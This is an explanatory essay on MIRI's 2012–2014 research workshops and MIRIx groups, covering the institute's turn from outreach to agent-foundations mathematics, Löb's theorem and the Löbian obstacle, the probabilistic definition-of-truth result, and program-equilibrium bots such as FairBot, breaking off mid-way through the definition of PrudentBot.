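# MIRI's research workshops and MIRIx groups as a way of producing alignment theory

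## What MIRI wanted to produce, and why it chose workshops

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger that machines smarter than people could pose to humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name early in 2013. By 2006 most of its effort went into outreach, especially a yearly conference called the Singularity Summit. Between 2012 and 2016 it instead tried to create a branch of mathematics about how an idealised agent should reason and decide, because it believed nobody could build a safe advanced AI without one. MIRI called this work "Friendly AI research" in 2013 and later "agent foundations". It is part of what researchers now call alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend.

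MIRI did this outside universities, through research workshops, MIRIx groups and an online forum. The workshops came first, and the thinking behind them shaped the other two. Each workshop brought together invited participants, usually between 4 and 13, for three days to three weeks. MIRIx groups were local groups that ran their own meetings on MIRI's problems and billed MIRI for expenses. MIRI said a meeting could be a few friends reading papers over snacks, or several days of research on one approach. The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a website for technical posts, opened to the public in March 2015.

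### From outreach to mathematics

MIRI announced its shift to research in April 2013, in the post *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*. It had previously also run training in rational thinking and the Summit, but a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, had taken over the training, and Singularity University had bought the Summit. According to the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute had provisionally decided on less outreach in mid-2012, when it began to negotiate the sale of the Summit. Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, described the move to supporters in MIRI's *Greetings from the Executive Director* (2013) as a transition "from movement-building to research".

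Part of MIRI's reasoning was that others were better placed to do public outreach. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had stepped up its public work on AI risk, and a new centre at Cambridge was starting to do the same. Both had the prestige of a university, which MIRI could not match. MIRI also doubted that more outreach was worth much.

MIRI still had to decide what kind of research to do. It had produced expository papers, strategic papers (how AI might develop, and which interventions might help) and some theory of Friendly AI. It called a theoretical problem a "math problem" if someone could state it crisply and a "philosophy problem" if nobody yet could. How to extrapolate human values was a philosophy problem. MIRI hoped that all philosophy problems would eventually become math problems, just as Claude Shannon had formalized information and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern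 had formalized rational choice.

For 2013 MIRI chose the mathematics for practical reasons. Good strategic or philosophical work was hard to buy, since few people had the background and much of the existing analysis had been shared in conversation but not written up. A mathematician, by contrast, could pick up a well-stated problem quickly and enjoy it without sharing MIRI's worries about AI. As evidence, MIRI reported that within hours of its posting a draft result that spring, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers and several other professional mathematicians had read it and commented. A strategy paper would probably not have drawn that attention. But commenting takes an evening at most, and the episode did not show whether such people would go on to work on MIRI's problems.

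In October 2013, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky defended their plans to three sceptical acquaintances: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford researcher who had attended a workshop that April; and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Muehlhauser explained a further motive: technical problems attracted very able people more easily than strategic ones did, and once those people were in the room he could get them thinking about strategy too. Steinhardt was not convinced that mathematicians had the best skills for the job.

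Yudkowsky argued that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI should "just go do it". The strategy was to find people who could map the theoretical problems and then fund them, and workshops were the tactic. He intended the results for an AI project that had taken safety seriously from its first day, and had little hope of handing finished results to a careless one thirty years later. He wanted a community of people who do research rather than people who influence others.

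### Why workshops came before hiring

MIRI had very few people to do this research. Muehlhauser reported in the research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* that at the end of 2013 it had five full-time staff, of whom four ran operations and one, Yudkowsky, did research. He thought the ratio defensible because capable administrators were easier to find than capable researchers, and because universities wasted their best people's time on teaching, grant applications and committees. Agent foundations had no departments, journal or doctoral students, and until 2013 it had very little literature. Muehlhauser's list of MIRI's public work on the theory from 2000 to 2012 consists of a few non-technical essays, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three "somewhat technical" papers by two other researchers. Yudkowsky had worked out a good deal more, some of it with Marcello Herreshoff, later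 a Google engineer, but no one had yet written most of it up.

MIRI held off on hiring mathematicians, the obvious remedy, partly because it lacked money and partly because it did not know what it would be hiring them for. It expected further workshops that year to have four to eight participants and cost about $5,000 each. At that price it could vary the format and the guests and see what produced results, whereas a salaried post would commit it to one guess about what would work. It was also encouraged by a week-long trial in November 2012 with only four people, which it called "surprisingly productive".

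Muehlhauser stated three aims for the workshops and the accompanying written problem descriptions: to identify researchers whom MIRI should hire full-time, to expose more researchers to the agenda, and to make concrete progress on the open problems. It was hard for one kind of meeting to serve all three. Recruiting and exposure call for newcomers, who need teaching before they can contribute, while progress probably comes faster among people who already know the material. The guest lists reflect this tension. For example, MIRI (2014) announced a workshop for May 2014 whose nine participants had all attended earlier ones.

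People joined workshops by invitation or by applying. MIRI encouraged anyone with a strong mathematical background to apply even if no scheduled date suited them, because applicants heard about workshops long before the public did. Only a minority of those who applied in 2013 attended a workshop that year. MIRI kept a page of recommended courses for people who lacked the background. Nate Soares, then a Google engineer, studied several of the textbooks on it and attended a workshop by the end of that year.

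Each 2013 workshop opened with a day or two of tutorials on the problems it would cover. Some guests came only for the first day, as the mathematician Nik Weaver did in December 2013. MIRI's *7 New Technical Reports and a New Paper* (2013) records that he gave a tutorial on a paper he had written in response to MIRI's work. After the tutorials, participants worked on the problems in groups and at whiteboards. When someone at one workshop suggested going out to dinner, a researcher asked what they would talk about in a restaurant without whiteboards, and they ordered in.

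Most of the meetings took place in Berkeley, where MIRI had moved to a larger office two and a half blocks from the university campus, partly to host such events. Muehlhauser ran the logistics of several workshops himself. In the operations part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, he expressed regret about this because it was a poor use of an executive's time.

MIRI had held one such meeting before, in March 2010, when Yudkowsky, Wei Dai, Stuart Armstrong, Gary Drescher and Anna Salamon met for a workshop on decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. About a dozen others attended some of the discussions. The workshop led to a closed mailing list that continued for years afterwards. In MIRI's review, Muehlhauser credited the list with much of the recent progress on timeless decision theory, which was Yudkowsky's, and updateless decision theory, which was largely Dai's. Very roughly,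 an agent following either theory chooses as though it were determining the output of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning occurs, including inside other agents' predictions of it.

The 2010 case is an argument for workshops, because a few days of talk started a collaboration that ran for years at almost no cost. Most of the people who then did the work were not employed by MIRI. Muehlhauser named Dai, Armstrong, Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov, and he left most of their results out of his count of MIRI's output because MIRI had "enabled" the work without really producing it. Some of the contacts lasted, and *Research Workshops*, MIRI's own list of its meetings, includes Dai, Drescher and Slepnev among the guests of September 2013. But the case is also a warning about workshops, because a closed list is a poor way to start a field. A graduate student who might have liked the problems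 had no way to read the discussion.

### Proof, self-reference and Löb's theorem

Most of what the workshops produced rests on a small stock of ideas from mathematical logic.

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving new statements from old ones, with each step simple enough for a machine to check. A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier statements. For example, if x′ means the number after x, then 1 is 0′ and 2 is 0′′. Suppose the axioms are x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′. We can then formally prove that 1 + 1 = 2, because 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′ by the second axiom and (0′ + 0)′ = 0′′ by the first.

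A proof is a finite string of symbols, so a number can encode it, and "the statement S has a proof" becomes a statement of arithmetic, which logicians write □S. In 1931 Kurt Gödel used this coding to construct a statement G that is equivalent to "G has no proof". If a system proves G, it also proves □G, because checking a proof is a routine calculation that the system can carry out. But it can also derive from G that G has no proof, which contradicts □G. A consistent system therefore does not prove G, which means that G is true.

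Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that a consistent system cannot prove in general that its own proofs are reliable. The theorem states that if a system proves "if S is provable, then S is true," written □S → S, for some statement S, then it already proves S. A system that proved this for every S would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The proof of the theorem uses another self-referring statement, L, built to be equivalent to □L → S.

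1. Suppose L has a proof. Then the system can prove that it has one, and since L amounts to "□L → S", the system can go on to prove S. All this reasoning fits inside the system, so the system proves □L → □S.
2. By assumption the system also proves □S → S. Put together, these give □L → S.
3. But □L → S is equivalent to L. So the system has now proved L, and by checking that proof it proves □L.
4. From □L and □L → S it derives S.

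For example, let S be "0 = 1". A system that proves "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" has in effect proved that it is consistent, meaning that it will never prove 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it then proves 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

MIRI cared about this because it affects how a machine can improve itself. Imagine a program that controls a valve on a pressure tank and moves the valve only after proving, in a formal system T, that the move is safe. An engineer offers a faster replacement that will follow the same rule and also use T. Before handing over control, the old program has to prove that the replacement is safe. It cannot check the replacement's future moves one at a time, because the point of the replacement is to find moves the old program would not. So it must argue in general that, because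 the replacement will make a move only if T proves the move safe, any move it makes will be safe.

That "therefore" is the step from □S to S. By Löb's theorem, T can justify it only for moves that T already proves safe. If T justified it for every possible move, T would also prove that every possible move is safe, including the ones that burst the tank. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. The program could accept a successor that uses a weaker system whose soundness T can prove, but that successor would have to accept a still weaker one. Each round of self-improvement would then reduce what the program can prove.

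The main early treatment is Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A "tiling" agent approves successors much like itself, including in their goals, so the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle in a purely logical setting. They had only a crude extension to agents that reason with probabilities, and they left open what criterion such an agent should use to judge changes to itself. They acknowledged this gap, which is large because any real machine has to act on uncertain information.

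### Unfinished calculations, and programs that read each other

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that logic already settles but that one has not had the time to work out. For example, the definition of pi determines its 10^100th decimal digit, but nobody has calculated it, and a sensible person asked to bet would give each possible digit a chance of about one in ten. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this, because it requires anyone who is certain of some axioms to be equally certain of everything that follows from them. The true digit should therefore get probability 1 and the other nine should get 0. The problem is to work out what rules probabilities for such statements should obey and how they should improve as the reasoner computes more.

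Assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements is harder than it may seem. After the workshop of July 2013, a participant published a method that amounts to generating theories at random, discarding those with a detectable contradiction, and counting how often a statement appears in the rest. In the comments under the post, *Some MIRI Workshop Stuff*, a reader asked how the method would handle someone who knows arithmetic but not the last digit of the trillionth prime. If the method starts with the axioms of arithmetic, they already determine the digit, and the method becomes a search for a proof. If it starts only with particular sums such as 1 + 1 = 2, and not the general laws of addition, it may give 2 + 2 = 4 a probability near one half. The proposed fix was to include the axioms but limit how deeply the method checks for contradictions. The reasoner then respects the laws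 it has had time to notice and remains uncertain about the rest. The reader liked the idea but still doubted that it would degrade gracefully when computing time was short.

The remaining problem comes from game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores one point more whatever the other player does, so in the standard analysis both players defect and get 1 point each, although they would have got 2 each by cooperating.

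The players can also be computer programs, each of which receives the other's source code before it moves. Each program's choice can then depend on the other's code, so the other side's choice is no longer fixed. A one-line program can exploit this by cooperating if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defecting otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate, and neither programmer gains by submitting something else. Economists and computer scientists knew the trick well before MIRI took it up, and Moshe Tennenholtz had developed the theory under the name "program equilibrium". But adding a blank line to one copy makes the two programs defect against each other, even though it doesn't change how either program works. Having each program simulate the other doesn't obviously help, because the first would simulate the second simulating the first, and so on without end. MIRI wanted a program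 that could recognise a cooperative partner from what its code does, however the code is written.

### Why MIRI thought this mattered for AI

MIRI thought an advanced AI would sooner or later rewrite parts of itself, and that this changes what counts as good enough evidence of safety. A small chance of failure at every rewrite adds up over thousands of rewrites. A proof carries no such independent risk at each step if its axioms are true, so something like proof looked suitable for changes to the parts of a system that determine its goals. Yudkowsky did not want to prove everything, and in the Open Philanthropy transcript he was fairly relaxed about putting a statistically trained vision module inside a Friendly AI. He was alarmed by statistical training of components that choose policies or alter the system's own code. Steinhardt suspected him of distrusting statistical guarantees altogether.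 Yudkowsky answered that he trusted them for the conditions they covered, but that a real-world trial is not drawn from the same distribution as the ten thousand simulated trials before it.

Nobody at MIRI claimed that a real AI would look like the agents in these papers. The post that introduced the tiling paper used chess as an analogy. A recipe for perfect play with unlimited computing power is far from a working chess computer, but someone who can't give even that recipe is confused about the game and has no hope of building a player with limited computing power.

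One reader of the post objected that there were so many possible models of a self-improving AI that work on any single one was very unlikely to matter. He argued that one might as well model it on the Chinese economy, which also improves itself while pursuing a goal. He would have preferred to put the effort into training people to think well and placing them where they could be useful later. Yudkowsky replied that a first formalisation is worth having even if it is wrong, because it lets people state exactly what it cannot do, and that a paper on a self-reproducing economy with stable prices would interest him for the same reason. This is a fair defence of starting with an imperfect model, but it does not address the reader's estimate of how likely the work was to matter. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already conceded in their announcement that nobody could be certain the chess analogy held.

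## November 2012: four people and a probabilistic definition of truth

From 11 to 18 November 2012, four people met to work on how a machine could reason about its own reasoning. MIRI listed them as Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Google employees, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had worked on the Löbian obstacle together in the summer of 2009. Christiano brought an idea for getting past a related obstacle, Tarski's theorem that a language cannot define its own truth. He proposed that a reasoner should assign probabilities to its sentences instead of calling them true or false, and he hoped to prove with a fixed-point theorem that such a reasoner could describe its own probabilities without contradiction.

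Yudkowsky recalled in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) that the four spent the week proving that one version of the idea after another could not work, or would not help with a self-modifying AI. A day after the workshop should have ended, they found a version that looked sound. They had expected a solution because a rational agent ought to be able to reflect on itself somehow. Without that reason, he thought, they would have come away with only impossibility results.

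### The liar sentence and two older ways round it

Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem is that no language rich enough to talk about its own sentences can define truth for them. If it could, it would have a predicate True such that True('φ') holds exactly when φ does, for every sentence φ, where 'φ' is the number that encodes φ. Gödel's coding also lets us build, for any property the language can express, a sentence that attributes this property to itself. If the property is "not true", we get the liar sentence G, which is equivalent to "G is not true". But by the definition of True, G is also equivalent to "G is true", which is a contradiction. Provability doesn't lead to this contradiction because a sentence can be true and still have no proof, as is the case with Gödel's sentence.

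The four wrote up their result as *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Its introduction, which MIRI excerpted in its *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), discusses two standard responses to Tarski. The more popular one is to talk about truth in one language only from within a second, richer language, which then needs a third language to talk about its own truth. The other, which the philosopher Saul Kripke developed in 1975, is to let some sentences be neither true nor false. The four found Kripke's approach unsatisfying because no predicate in such a language picks out the undefined sentences, and nothing limits how many there are. Many statements that matter to a reasoner studying itself become undefined along with the paradoxes. Probabilities preserve more information, since a sentence without a settled truth value can still be likely or unlikely.

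### Knowing one's own probabilities almost exactly

P(φ) is the probability assigned to the sentence φ. The four called P coherent if a total weight of 1 can be spread over all models (the ways things could be) so that P(φ) is always the total weight of the models in which φ is true. P is coherent exactly when it follows three rules: a sentence that logic guarantees has probability 1, a contradiction has probability 0, and P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) for any two sentences φ and ψ. By the third rule, if rain has probability 0.5 and rain with wind has probability 0.2, then rain without wind has probability 0.3.

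So far P describes the reasoner from outside. We now add a symbol for P, Prob, to the reasoner's own language, so that "Prob('φ') < 0.3" is itself a sentence with a probability. We want the reasoner to be right about itself, so it is natural to require that if P(φ) = r, the reasoner assigns probability 1 to "Prob('φ') = r".

No coherent P can meet this demand. Take a sentence G that amounts to "my probability is below 1". If P(G) is 1, the reasoner is certain of that and therefore certain that G is false, so P(G) should be 0. If P(G) is less than 1, the reasoner is certain of that and therefore certain that G is true, so P(G) should be 1.

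The four therefore asked for slightly less. Their reflection principle requires, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b, that

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Prob('φ') < b) = 1.

If P(φ) is 0.7, the reasoner is certain that its probability for φ lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.6999 and 0.7001. But the principle does not require it to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

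This small concession is enough to deal with the liar. Let G now be the sentence "my probability is below 0.3".

1. Suppose P(G) is above 0.3. By the reflection principle, the reasoner is certain that it is above 0.3. So it is certain that G is false, and P(G) is 0, which is not above 0.3.
2. Suppose P(G) is below 0.3. The reasoner is then certain that it is below 0.3, which is what G claims. So P(G) is 1, which is not below 0.3.
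3. The only value left is exactly 0.3, and here neither argument gets started. The principle covers only intervals that have 0.3 strictly inside them, and no such interval settles on which side of 0.3 the probability falls.

The same reasoning works for any p above 0 and up to 1, so "my probability is below p" must have probability exactly p. But the reasoner cannot be certain of this value. If it were certain that G's probability is 0.3, it would be certain that G is false, and P(G) would be 0. Instead it gives probability 0.3 to the claim that G's probability is below 0.3, since that claim is G. Yudkowsky described this as a 30 per cent chance that G's probability is a tiny bit under 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance that it is a tiny bit over.

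The reasoner can be certain that a number is within a millionth of 0.3, within a billionth, and so on for ever, and still be unsure how it compares with 0.3. This is possible because the axioms for numbers in ordinary first-order logic always have unintended models. In some of these, a number can differ from 0.3 by less than every positive fraction we can write down. The reasoner cannot exclude these models, so it can divide its belief among models that put the value on different sides of 0.3.

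The principle also has a converse. If the reasoner gives any positive probability to the claim that Prob('φ') lies between a and b, endpoints included, then P(φ) lies in that range. Otherwise P(φ) would be strictly outside the range, and the reasoner would be certain of that.

### Why such an assignment exists

We still need to show that some P satisfies the principle for all sentences at once. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which John Nash also used to prove that games have equilibria.

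The sentence G alone illustrates the idea. If we give the reasoner a provisional value x for the probability of G, it returns its own probability for G. We want an x for which the answer is also x. The answer is 1 if x is below 0.3 and 0 if x is above 0.3. At x = 0.3, the reasoner knows only that the value lies in various open intervals around 0.3, so any answer from 0 to 1 is permissible. On a graph, these answers form a vertical line at x = 0.3, which crosses the diagonal, where the answer equals x, at 0.3. Without the vertical line, the graph would jump from 1 to 0 and never meet the diagonal.

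The full proof treats every sentence in this way together.

1. Start with a consistent theory T, such as the usual axioms of set theory, that doesn't mention Prob. Let A be the set of coherent assignments, for the language with Prob added, that give probability 1 to everything in T. A has at least one member because T has a model. An average of two members is also a member, so A is convex. A is also compact, which roughly means that it is closed and bounded, with one dimension for each sentence.
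2. For each P in A, collect every statement "a < Prob('φ') < b" that is true of P. Let f(P) be the set of members of A that are certain of all these statements. These are the permissible answers to P.
3. There is always a permissible answer, because we can take a model of T and interpret Prob as P itself. Averages of permissible answers are also permissible.
4. Suppose a sequence of inputs approaches P, and a permissible answer to each approaches Q. Then Q must be a permissible answer to P. To see this, suppose P(φ) lies strictly between a and b. The inputs close enough to P also put φ strictly between a and b, so the answers to them are already certain of it, and Q is too. An exact version of the principle would fail here, because inputs can approach 0.3 without ever equalling it.
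5. These are the conditions of Kakutani's theorem, which then guarantees that some P is a permissible answer to itself. This P is certain of every true statement of the form "a < Prob('φ') < b", as the reflection principle requires.

The proof gives no method for finding this P. Yudkowsky said so when he announced the result, and he called for a computable version. A computable version requires a different definition of the reasoner, because a coherent P must give probability 1 to everything T proves and 0 to everything it refutes. If T includes arithmetic, no program can separate these two classes of sentences, so none can compute P even approximately. The result describes a reasoner that already knows every theorem, so it made no progress on the problem of logical uncertainty.

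Another difficulty for MIRI's hopes for self-modifying AI was that the reasoner knows about its own probabilities one sentence at a time but can't be certain that the reflection principle holds in general. If it were certain of the principle and of its own coherence, it could follow the three steps above and conclude that the probability of "my probability is below 0.3" is exactly 0.3, which would make the sentence certainly false. A later post, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle*, contains a stronger result. A coherent reasoner that satisfies the reflection principle cannot give any positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies a similar principle.

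This matters because the program controlling the pressure tank had to trust its successor in general, without checking every future move. The four had found a reasoner that is very accurate about itself but cannot fully trust its own accuracy. Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone had a computable version of the theory and had worked through how a self-modifying agent would use it.

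### What readers made of the draft

MIRI released the draft on 22 March 2013, and Yudkowsky invited comments on LessWrong, a discussion site he had founded. The mathematical physicist John Baez wrote about it on Google+, where others reshared his post 26 times, and then in a longer blog article. Some LessWrong readers were surprised to be impressed, including one who had never expected MIRI to deliver anything scientifically noteworthy. Another reader found the mathematics interesting but couldn't see how it was relevant to AI safety.

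One reader argued that the main theorem did not achieve the goal stated in the introduction. The draft did not show that P was definable in the original language, so perhaps the proof implicitly used a second language, as in the standard response to Tarski. He also suspected that the theorem was trivial. As printed, it applied the reflection principle only to sentences that don't contain Prob, and one could satisfy that version by giving every sentence probability 0 or 1.

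The complaint about triviality was correct about the theorem as printed, which was missing a mark. The theorem should also have covered sentences containing Prob, as the proof already did. Once those sentences are included, probabilities of 0 and 1 are not enough, because "my probability is below 0.5" can have neither. The correction also answers part of the complaint about a second language, since Prob applies to sentences that contain Prob, while a truth predicate in Tarski's scheme applies only to sentences of the language below it.

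Neither of the two replies to this reader dealt with definability, which is a serious issue in this area. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) discusses a framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir that gives probability 1 to every arithmetical sentence that is true of the ordinary numbers. If arithmetic could define such a probability function, it could also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. This doesn't carry over directly to the P of the November workshop, because P may remain uncertain about arithmetical sentences that T does not settle. But it shows why a reader might ask how the paper handled the definability mentioned in its title.

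Another reader worried that the principle only requires true statements about P to get probability 1, so one could satisfy it trivially by giving probability 1 to every statement about P, true or false. One of the four answered that a coherent P cannot give probability 1 both to the statement that a probability is above some number and to the statement that it is below that number. He also pointed out the converse described above. He would have liked the reasoner to make exact statements too, but he could accept the limitation because he never relied on exact comparisons of decimal numbers when he wrote code.

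The most troubling comment for MIRI's purposes was about decisions. Let G be "my probability is below 0.1", so that P(G) is 0.1. An agent can choose A, which gives 10 points if G is false and none if G is true, or B, which always gives 5. A is worth 9 points on average, so the agent should choose it. But suppose the agent is certain in advance that it will choose B. The reflection principle then places almost no limits on what it believes would happen if it chose A. It may believe that G would probably be true, which would make A worth less than 5 points. It therefore chooses B, as it expected. The agent satisfies every requirement in the draft but gets 4 points less on average than if it had chosen A.

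Another commenter had run into similar trouble applying the theory to updateless decision theory, and concluded that the reflection principle was too weak for the purpose. He suggested starting with ordinary game theory, where agents would rate each action by its expected payoff without conditioning on having chosen it. He argued that if such agents played against each other, they would reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only its own move. He thought every equilibrium could arise this way, but he had not worked through the proof.

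Nate Soares, who would become important to MIRI, also read the draft. Posting as So8res, he explained it line by line in *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, partly to teach himself the material. He admitted that he didn't yet know enough topology to follow the existence proof fully, but he noticed that the draft's three coherence rules, as stated, did not clearly force equivalent sentences to have equal probabilities. Readers couldn't even derive that "p and q" is as probable as "q and p", and they worked out a repair in the comments.

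MIRI also made a claim about set theory, which held up less well. Naive set theory allows a set for every property, and this leads to Bertrand Russell's paradox: the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself exactly when it isn't. With probabilities, one might hope to keep all these sets and say that Russell's set belongs to itself with probability one half. MIRI first announced that the workshop's framework provided a set theory of this kind, strong enough for ordinary mathematics. By March Yudkowsky said only that there were "whispers" of one, and that it could easily fail. MIRI promised a paper on the subject but named none when it reviewed its publications for 2013.

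### Earlier and later work on the same idea

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb had already combined probability with self-reference in *On the Probabilistic Convention T* (2008). The paper describes a reasoner that always gives a sentence the same probability as the claim that the sentence is true, so the liar sentence gets probability one half. Leitgeb showed that the theory is consistent even for a language with its own truth predicate, provided that probabilities only have to add up over finitely many alternatives. His probabilities are assigned from outside the language, whereas the November workshop put them into the language, so that sentences could refer to them.

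Abram Demski, who later attended MIRI's July 2013 workshop, had come closer in 2009. In a mailing-list message, *self-referential probability theory*, he suggested that a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities might escape the liar paradox. Matthias Heger had pointed out to him that one cannot infer from a sentence that it has probability 1, so the usual derivation of the paradox fails. Demski hoped that such a system could learn about itself and gradually climb Tarski's hierarchy of languages. He had only the beginnings of a formal theory, whereas the four proved that a probability assignment satisfying their principle exists.

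After the draft came out, Christiano presented the work at Harvard's logic seminar in October 2013, and MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) includes a video of the talk. Among academic philosophers, Catrin Campbell-Moore cited the draft in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015), published in the Review of Symbolic Logic. She chose a version of Kripke's approach, which the workshop's participants had found unsatisfying. In her theory, a problematic sentence may not have a single probability that can be expressed in the language. For some sentences, one can say only that the probability is at least 0 and at most 1. The workshop's approach gives every sentence an exact probability, but the reasoner can't always be certain what it is.

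Leitgeb attended the first day of one of MIRI's 2013 workshops. He later wrote *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) with Cezary Cieśliński and Leon Horsten. It examines which basic laws should govern probabilities assigned to statements about those same probabilities, and it also cites the workshop's paper. The result therefore reached some of the specialists best placed to judge it, but a citation is weak evidence of influence, and Campbell-Moore's paper offers an alternative to the workshop's construction rather than an extension of it.

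About a year after first reading the paper, the host of a MIRIx workshop in Seattle returned to it in *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*. His group had discussed sentences like "this sentence is probably true". If "probably" means "with probability above one half", the reflection principle allows such a sentence to have probability 0, one half or 1. In ordinary logic, Löb's theorem implies that the corresponding sentence, which asserts its own provability, is provable. The host therefore tried to prove a probabilistic version of the theorem.

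No journal or conference appears to have published *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Campbell-Moore listed it as an early draft she had consulted online in June 2013. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), by MIRI's own researchers, still cited it without naming a journal, and so did Leitgeb and his co-authors in 2022. Specialists could read and cite it anyway, and volunteers on LessWrong had found errors within days. But MIRI had no referee's report to show a mathematician who wanted an independent opinion before spending time on the problem.

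### What MIRI concluded from the week

MIRI described the November meeting as an experiment that had led it to adopt the workshop strategy because it succeeded. Four people had produced a new theorem in about a week, on a problem that professional logicians considered interesting. If this was typical, MIRI could get far more research from occasional meetings than from its one full-time researcher.

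One success was weak evidence for that. Christiano had brought the central idea, and two of the others had been working on the surrounding problems for years. The week shows that a small group can quickly criticise and repair a promising idea when everyone already understands the problem. It is less clear that a group without such an idea would have found one, or that newcomers could have contributed much.

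MIRI invited the original four back for its next workshop, to work with eight others from 3 to 11 April 2013 and then to continue on their own until 24 April.

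## April 2013: three weeks, twelve people and programs that cooperate by proof

The eight newcomers were Armstrong and Daniel Dewey of Oxford, Benja Fallenstein of the University of Vienna, Patrick LaVictoire of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Steinhardt and J. Taylor of Stanford, and Andrew Critch and Qiaochu Yuan of Berkeley. MIRI had expected only the original four to stay for all three weeks, but five did.

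MIRI wanted to try as many open problems with as many people as it could, hoping to learn which problems were tractable and which people were worth inviting again. MIRI reported the most progress on three lines of work. Participants improved the reflection principle from the previous November, although MIRI's list of workshops, whose latest entry is from 2018, still describes that result as being written up. They also worked on programs that cooperate by proving things about each other, and on Fallenstein's idea for getting past the Löbian obstacle.

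### FairBot

The work on cooperation led to the workshop's main paper. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies the game when it is played by programs that read each other's source code. As before, each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. X(Y) = C means that program X cooperates when given the code of Y, and X(Y) = D means that it defects.

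They used the name CliqueBot for the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee had each described it in the 1980s, before Tennenholtz built the theory of program equilibrium on it in 2004. Other theorists extended this work to coalitions and to players with private information. Programmers could allow for trivial differences in code by adding a list of approved partners, but then a person has to work out in advance which programs to trust.

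The workshop's participants wanted a program that could do some of this reasoning itself and still be safe. They called a program X unexploitable if no program Y defects against X while X cooperates with Y. DefectBot, which always defects, is trivially unexploitable. It can exploit CooperateBot, which always cooperates.

Given the code of X, FairBot searches for a proof that X(FairBot) = C. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. FairBot's definition can refer to its own code for the same reason that Gödel's sentence can refer to itself. FairBot is unexploitable as long as everything PA proves is true, because it cooperates only when its opponent provably cooperates too.

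What FairBot does against a copy of itself is less clear, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with its definition. Slepnev had shown that the two copies cooperate. Let S be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If S has a proof in PA, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. PA can prove this implication, written □S → S, from FairBot's definition alone. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves S, so FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.

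This argument relies on both players being the same program. The paper also gives a version for two FairBots that different people might have written. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The first program cooperates if it finds a proof of B, so PA proves □B → A. In the same way, PA proves □A → B.
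2. A proof of "A and B" would give a proof of A and a proof of B. By step 1, both A and B would then be true.
3. So PA proves that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B", and both programs cooperate.

There is no matching argument for mutual defection. Suppose PA proved that the first program defects. To conclude that the second also defects, we would have to know that PA does not prove that the first cooperates. This follows only if PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. The two cases differ because FairBot acts on finding a proof of cooperation, not a proof of defection.

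The programs can be written in different programming languages and search for proofs in different formal systems. It is enough that both systems can prove everything that some weaker system proves, and that the weaker system can carry out the argument. The two systems may even contradict each other on other matters.

A pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium. If a player replaces one of them with another program, the remaining FairBot cooperates only if the new program provably cooperates back, so the player never scores more than 2.

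### PrudentBot

FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, and so scores 2 where it could safely have scored 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues thought that calling such a defection unfair treats the programs too much like people. They imagined someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could "defect" by mutating into something much more dangerous, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, but nobody thinks the patient should infect others for the virus's benefit.

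In the post announcing the paper, also titled *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, LaVictoire argued more generally that any natural process that doesn't predict what we do is in effect a CooperateBot or a DefectBot. He said a sensible agent should not make concessions to such a process, for example to rocks for not falling on it. He added that if we care about the other party's welfare, our payoffs change and the game may no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

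PrudentBot repairs this weakness by adding a second test. It cooperates with X only if both of the following hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
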